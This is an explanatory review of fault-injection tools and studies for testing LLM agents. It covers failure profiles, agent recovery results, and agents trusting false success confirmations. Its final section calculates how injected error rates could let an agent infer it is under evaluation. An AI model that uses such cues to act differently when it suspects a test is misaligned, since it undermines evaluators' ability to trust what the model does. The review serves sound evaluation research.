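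It is also hard to tell from a thread how many calls failed, because one permanent bug may break thousands. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge the reporting bias and call the result a stress profile. They consider its shape consistent with a study of software faults in 18 space missions, but only 61.4% of those faults were reliably reproducible.

Iannillo and colleagues set the profile's 30-second delay by hand instead of deriving it from the reports. They chose half of the benchmark's 60-second timeout. A longer delay might have caused a timeout, and a much shorter one might have been hard to distinguish from normal variation between calls. An agent without a clock can't notice the delay.

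The failure probability for intermittent faults comes from a formula:

a = 0.3 × (intermittent reports / permanent reports)

For explicit errors, a, the chance that an intermittent fault makes a given call fail, is 0.3 × 669 / 9,075, or about 2.2%. The formula uses the proportion of reports that describe intermittent faults as the failure rate of an intermittently faulty tool. These are different quantities, because a tool that fails on half its calls and one that fails on 1% of them would each produce one intermittent report. At 2.2% per call, most of these faults end after about four calls without causing an error. The proxy then draws again from the profile, and nine times out of ten it draws a permanent fault.

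As a result, only 9 of the 1,905 faults that MCP-Injector produced in the experiment were transient or intermittent. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about errors that go away by themselves, such as an occasional 503.

### Agents whose tools stay broken

The experiment used 25 tasks, each with its own MCP server. Two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, attempted every task in three harnesses under three conditions: without the proxy, with the proxy passing everything through, and with faults. Three repetitions of each combination made 1,350 runs, which the paper calls cells.

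Another language model scored the results from 0 to 10. The average score for task completion fell from 8.08 with the pass-through proxy to 3.23 with faults. Agents still finished 88% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and harness, but their answers were much worse.

The pass-through proxy made no significant difference to the scores after correction for 18 comparisons. But one combination of model and harness scored slightly lower on all three measures, so a small effect is possible there. Iannillo and colleagues estimate that the proxy adds 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per call. This is small compared with the 2 to 15 seconds the model usually takes for a turn, but a program that times only the tool call could detect it.

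The large fall in scores is unsurprising, because a permanent fault affected all of a server's tools, usually from the first call. The number of faults in a run made little difference to the score, probably because the first fault had already lowered it. The larger model didn't keep a greater share of its normal score than the smaller one, although the uncertainty is too wide to rule out a modest difference.

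Agents usually reacted as if the failure were temporary or their own mistake. They changed a parameter, retried the call or switched to another tool. After several refusals, one agent wrote, "Might be permission issue; perhaps we cannot get data." That is a sensible reading of an access error. No agent mentions a test in the reasoning quoted in the paper.

### Rate limits that don't count requests

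*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) injects faults into mocks instead of real servers. The mocks cover scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and each keeps its own state, so the software can check whether the agent actually booked a flight. Each of the three fault profiles makes a fixed proportion of tool calls fail, and the table shows how those failures divide among the fault types.

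| Fault | Light: 7.5% of calls | Medium: 17.5% of calls | Heavy: 27.5% of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary timeout | 40% | 25% | 15% |
| High latency | 30% | – | – |
| Empty response | 30% | – | – |
| Soft rate limit | – | 25% | – |
| Hard rate limit | – | – | 15% |
| Partial response | – | 20% | 15% |
| Changed response format | – | 15% | 20% |
| Outdated data | – | 15% | – |
| Connection reset | – | – | 15% |
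| Cascading failure | – | – | 20% |

A soft rate limit is a 429 error that an agent can get past by retrying later. A hard rate limit represents a suspended account, so retrying doesn't help. Gupta ran only the medium profile, so the agents never encountered a hard limit. The medium profile's failure rate is about 290 times the average that Bermbach and Wittern measured in 2018.

Gupta tested ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion agents, which also review their own failures. The medium profile lowered reliability by 7.5% for ReAct and 10% for Reflexion. ReAct agents recovered from 38 of the 47 faults they encountered, and Reflexion agents from 35 of 52.

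In a separate experiment, Gupta injected one type of fault at a time:

| Faults injected | Successful episodes, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 |
| Partial responses only | 78 |
| Mixture | 77 |
| Rate limits only | 75 |

Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm and suggests that agents struggle with waiting and retrying. But timeouts and rate limits differ by only four episodes (exact test, p ≈ 0.2), so the difference could easily be due to chance.

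The test also can't show whether an agent waits correctly, because the injector refuses calls at random, like the simple mock described earlier. Some agents abandoned their tasks after a 429, which counts as a failure in this test. But on GitHub, with 50 minutes left until the limit resets, it might be best to stop and tell the user.

### Three errors in ten calls

The AgentChaos project page lists four schedules for its faults. A fault can hit one call, every call, each call with a probability of 30%, or the first three calls. The last two schedules can have the same average error rate but put an agent in very different situations, because the 30% schedule spreads failures randomly across the run and the other puts them all at the start.

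AgentChaos applies them to calls to the language model, but the arithmetic is the same for a tool. Suppose an agent has to complete seven requests and repeats each one until it succeeds. With the burst, it makes ten calls and the first three fail. With independent errors at 30%, it also makes ten calls and has three failures on average. The table shows what the agent sees if the tool's code first retries a failed request without reporting it.

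| Unreported retries per request | Independent errors | Burst |
|---|---|---|
| None | Errors on 2.1 of the 7 requests, on average | Three errors on the first request, none afterwards |
| Two | 17% chance of seeing any error | Always one error, on the first request |
| Three | 5.5% chance of seeing any error | No errors |

If errors are independent, each retry has a 70% chance of working, so every additional retry cuts the chance that a request fails by the same factor. With the burst, a request still fails after two retries but succeeds on the third. An evaluator who tests only the burst could therefore conclude that a harness is fragile if it allows two retries, or perfectly robust if it allows three.

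*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) reports a test with simulated faults in which software was limited to one recovery attempt. Software that only repeated failed steps completed 85.3% of tasks, while software that chose a remedy based on the type of failure completed 94.0%. Some of the simulated faults, such as outdated data, can't be fixed by retrying.

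Both schedules count calls and ignore time, so neither behaves like a typical outage. Suppose a live service is down for 30 seconds. Four attempts within one second will all fail. If the client waits 5, 10 and 20 seconds between attempts, its fourth attempt comes after 35 seconds and succeeds. With a burst of three failures, the fourth attempt succeeds in both cases, so the test can't show whether a client waits between attempts.

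The AgentChaos page describes its three failures as equivalent to a real-world burst of rate limiting. A real rate limit would reject a client's first three calls only if another program had already used up the allowance.

### Errors that look like results

AgentChaos can return an HTTP 500 from the model's provider, cut the model's response to 30% of its length or garble its characters. It reports that the share of programming tasks agents solve falls by up to about 50 percentage points. According to the project page, agents often detect obvious errors and retry, but they mistake a shortened response for a complete one. Because the faults affect the model's own output, they test the software around the model more than the model's judgement about its tools.

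Silent faults in tool results also seem to be the hardest for agents, since a plausible wrong number doesn't alert them to a problem as an error message does. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes another program that changes tool responses on their way to the agent, and reports results for twelve types of fault. On average, agents passed between 4.2 and 5.2 of 10 tests for each of the four data-quality faults, and between 7.8 and 10 for each of the other eight.

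An agent may accept wrong data simply because it never had a chance to find out that the data was wrong. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined this in simulated shops and airlines. In one of its injected faults, the agent asks to change a flight and the tool reports success, but the reservation stays as it was. The agent can discover this only by reading the reservation again.

In 141 runs with this fault, agents relied on the false confirmation 101 times, for example by telling the user that the flight had been changed.

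| When the unchanged reservation appeared | Runs that relied on the false confirmation |
|---|---|
| Before the agent relied on it | 17 |
| Afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

The error spread in the 101 runs, but only 17 of them involved an agent ignoring evidence it already had. An evaluator who reports a single failure rate mixes these cases together.

The proportions also varied greatly between models. GPT-5.6 Luna read the reservation in time in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never read it in any of its 30. When He and colleagues removed an interface cue to check the reservation, agents relied on the false confirmation in all 115 compared runs, up from 76 with the cue.

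A proxy that falsely reports success produces the same symptoms as a replay that doesn't remember earlier requests, so an agent that checks carefully could mistake this fault for a sign that the whole airline is fake. The test would then measure how the agent behaves when it suspects a mock, instead of how it recovers from an error as intended.

### The same error in another place

Where an injected error appears in the conversation can matter as much as its wording. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) compared positions using 13 open models. They tested three kinds of error: temporary errors, such as a 503, where the agent should repeat the call; errors the agent could correct; and errors such as a refused permission, where it should stop and tell the user.

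When a temporary error stayed in the tool's result, where harnesses normally put it, five of the first six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. Woo and colleagues then removed the failed call and put the error in a note attached to the user's message. With this change, the same five models almost always responded correctly to temporary and correctable errors.

The change had a serious side effect in Llama models. After an unfixable error, Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with the original layout but in 2% with the failed call removed. When Woo and colleagues kept the failed call and put the note in a new user message after it, the model stopped every time. The notes in these comparisons included advice on what to do, so the results don't show how well the models diagnosed errors on their own.

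Two evaluators could therefore inject the same 503 through different harnesses and get opposite results. To predict how an agent will handle a live failure, they should deliver the injected error to the agent's context the same way a live one would arrive, with the service's usual wording.

Injected timeouts can also be safer to retry than live ones. MCP-Injector never contacts the server when it drops a call, so the agent can safely try again. On a live service, the connection may break after the server has processed the request. Woo and colleagues warn that a timeout doesn't prove an action failed, and that a retry may repeat it. An agent that learns to retry every timed-out payment would do well with this kind of injected fault but might charge a real customer twice.

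### Whether faults make a test more convincing

These tools are for testing recovery, and a good recovery test needs many failures and an evaluator who knows exactly what went wrong and when. To resemble a live service, the tools would have to inject failures that are mostly rare, come in bursts and depend on time. Iannillo and colleagues' profile is realistic in that people have reported such faults, but a typical session with a working service doesn't have every tool broken from the start.

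None of these studies seems to have measured whether injected faults make an agent less likely to suspect it is being tested. The AgentChaos page says a faulty response "looks real to agent", but the results it lists are about task success and fault diagnosis.

Injecting errors at a realistic rate would probably help very little, since the earlier calculations showed how weak a clue their absence is.

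High error rates could even reveal to an agent that it is being tested. Suppose an injector makes each call fail with a probability of 17.5%, while a live service fails independently once in 1,000 calls. An agent making 20 calls would see exactly two failures 18% of the time with the injector and about 0.02% of the time with the live service, so this result is nearly 1,000 times as likely with the injector. If one live session in 100 falls in a bad period with as many errors as the injector causes, the ratio drops to about 90 to 1. An agent that doesn't know the service's usual failure rate can conclude much less.

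Agents can also draw the wrong conclusion from a failure, as one did in Baek and colleagues' flight-booking task. Adding faults may therefore make some agents more suspicious, even when the faults are perfectly realistic.

Evaluators could measure the effect of injected faults by running the same audits with and without them and comparing the realism win rates. Delays would need a separate experiment with agents that can read a clock.
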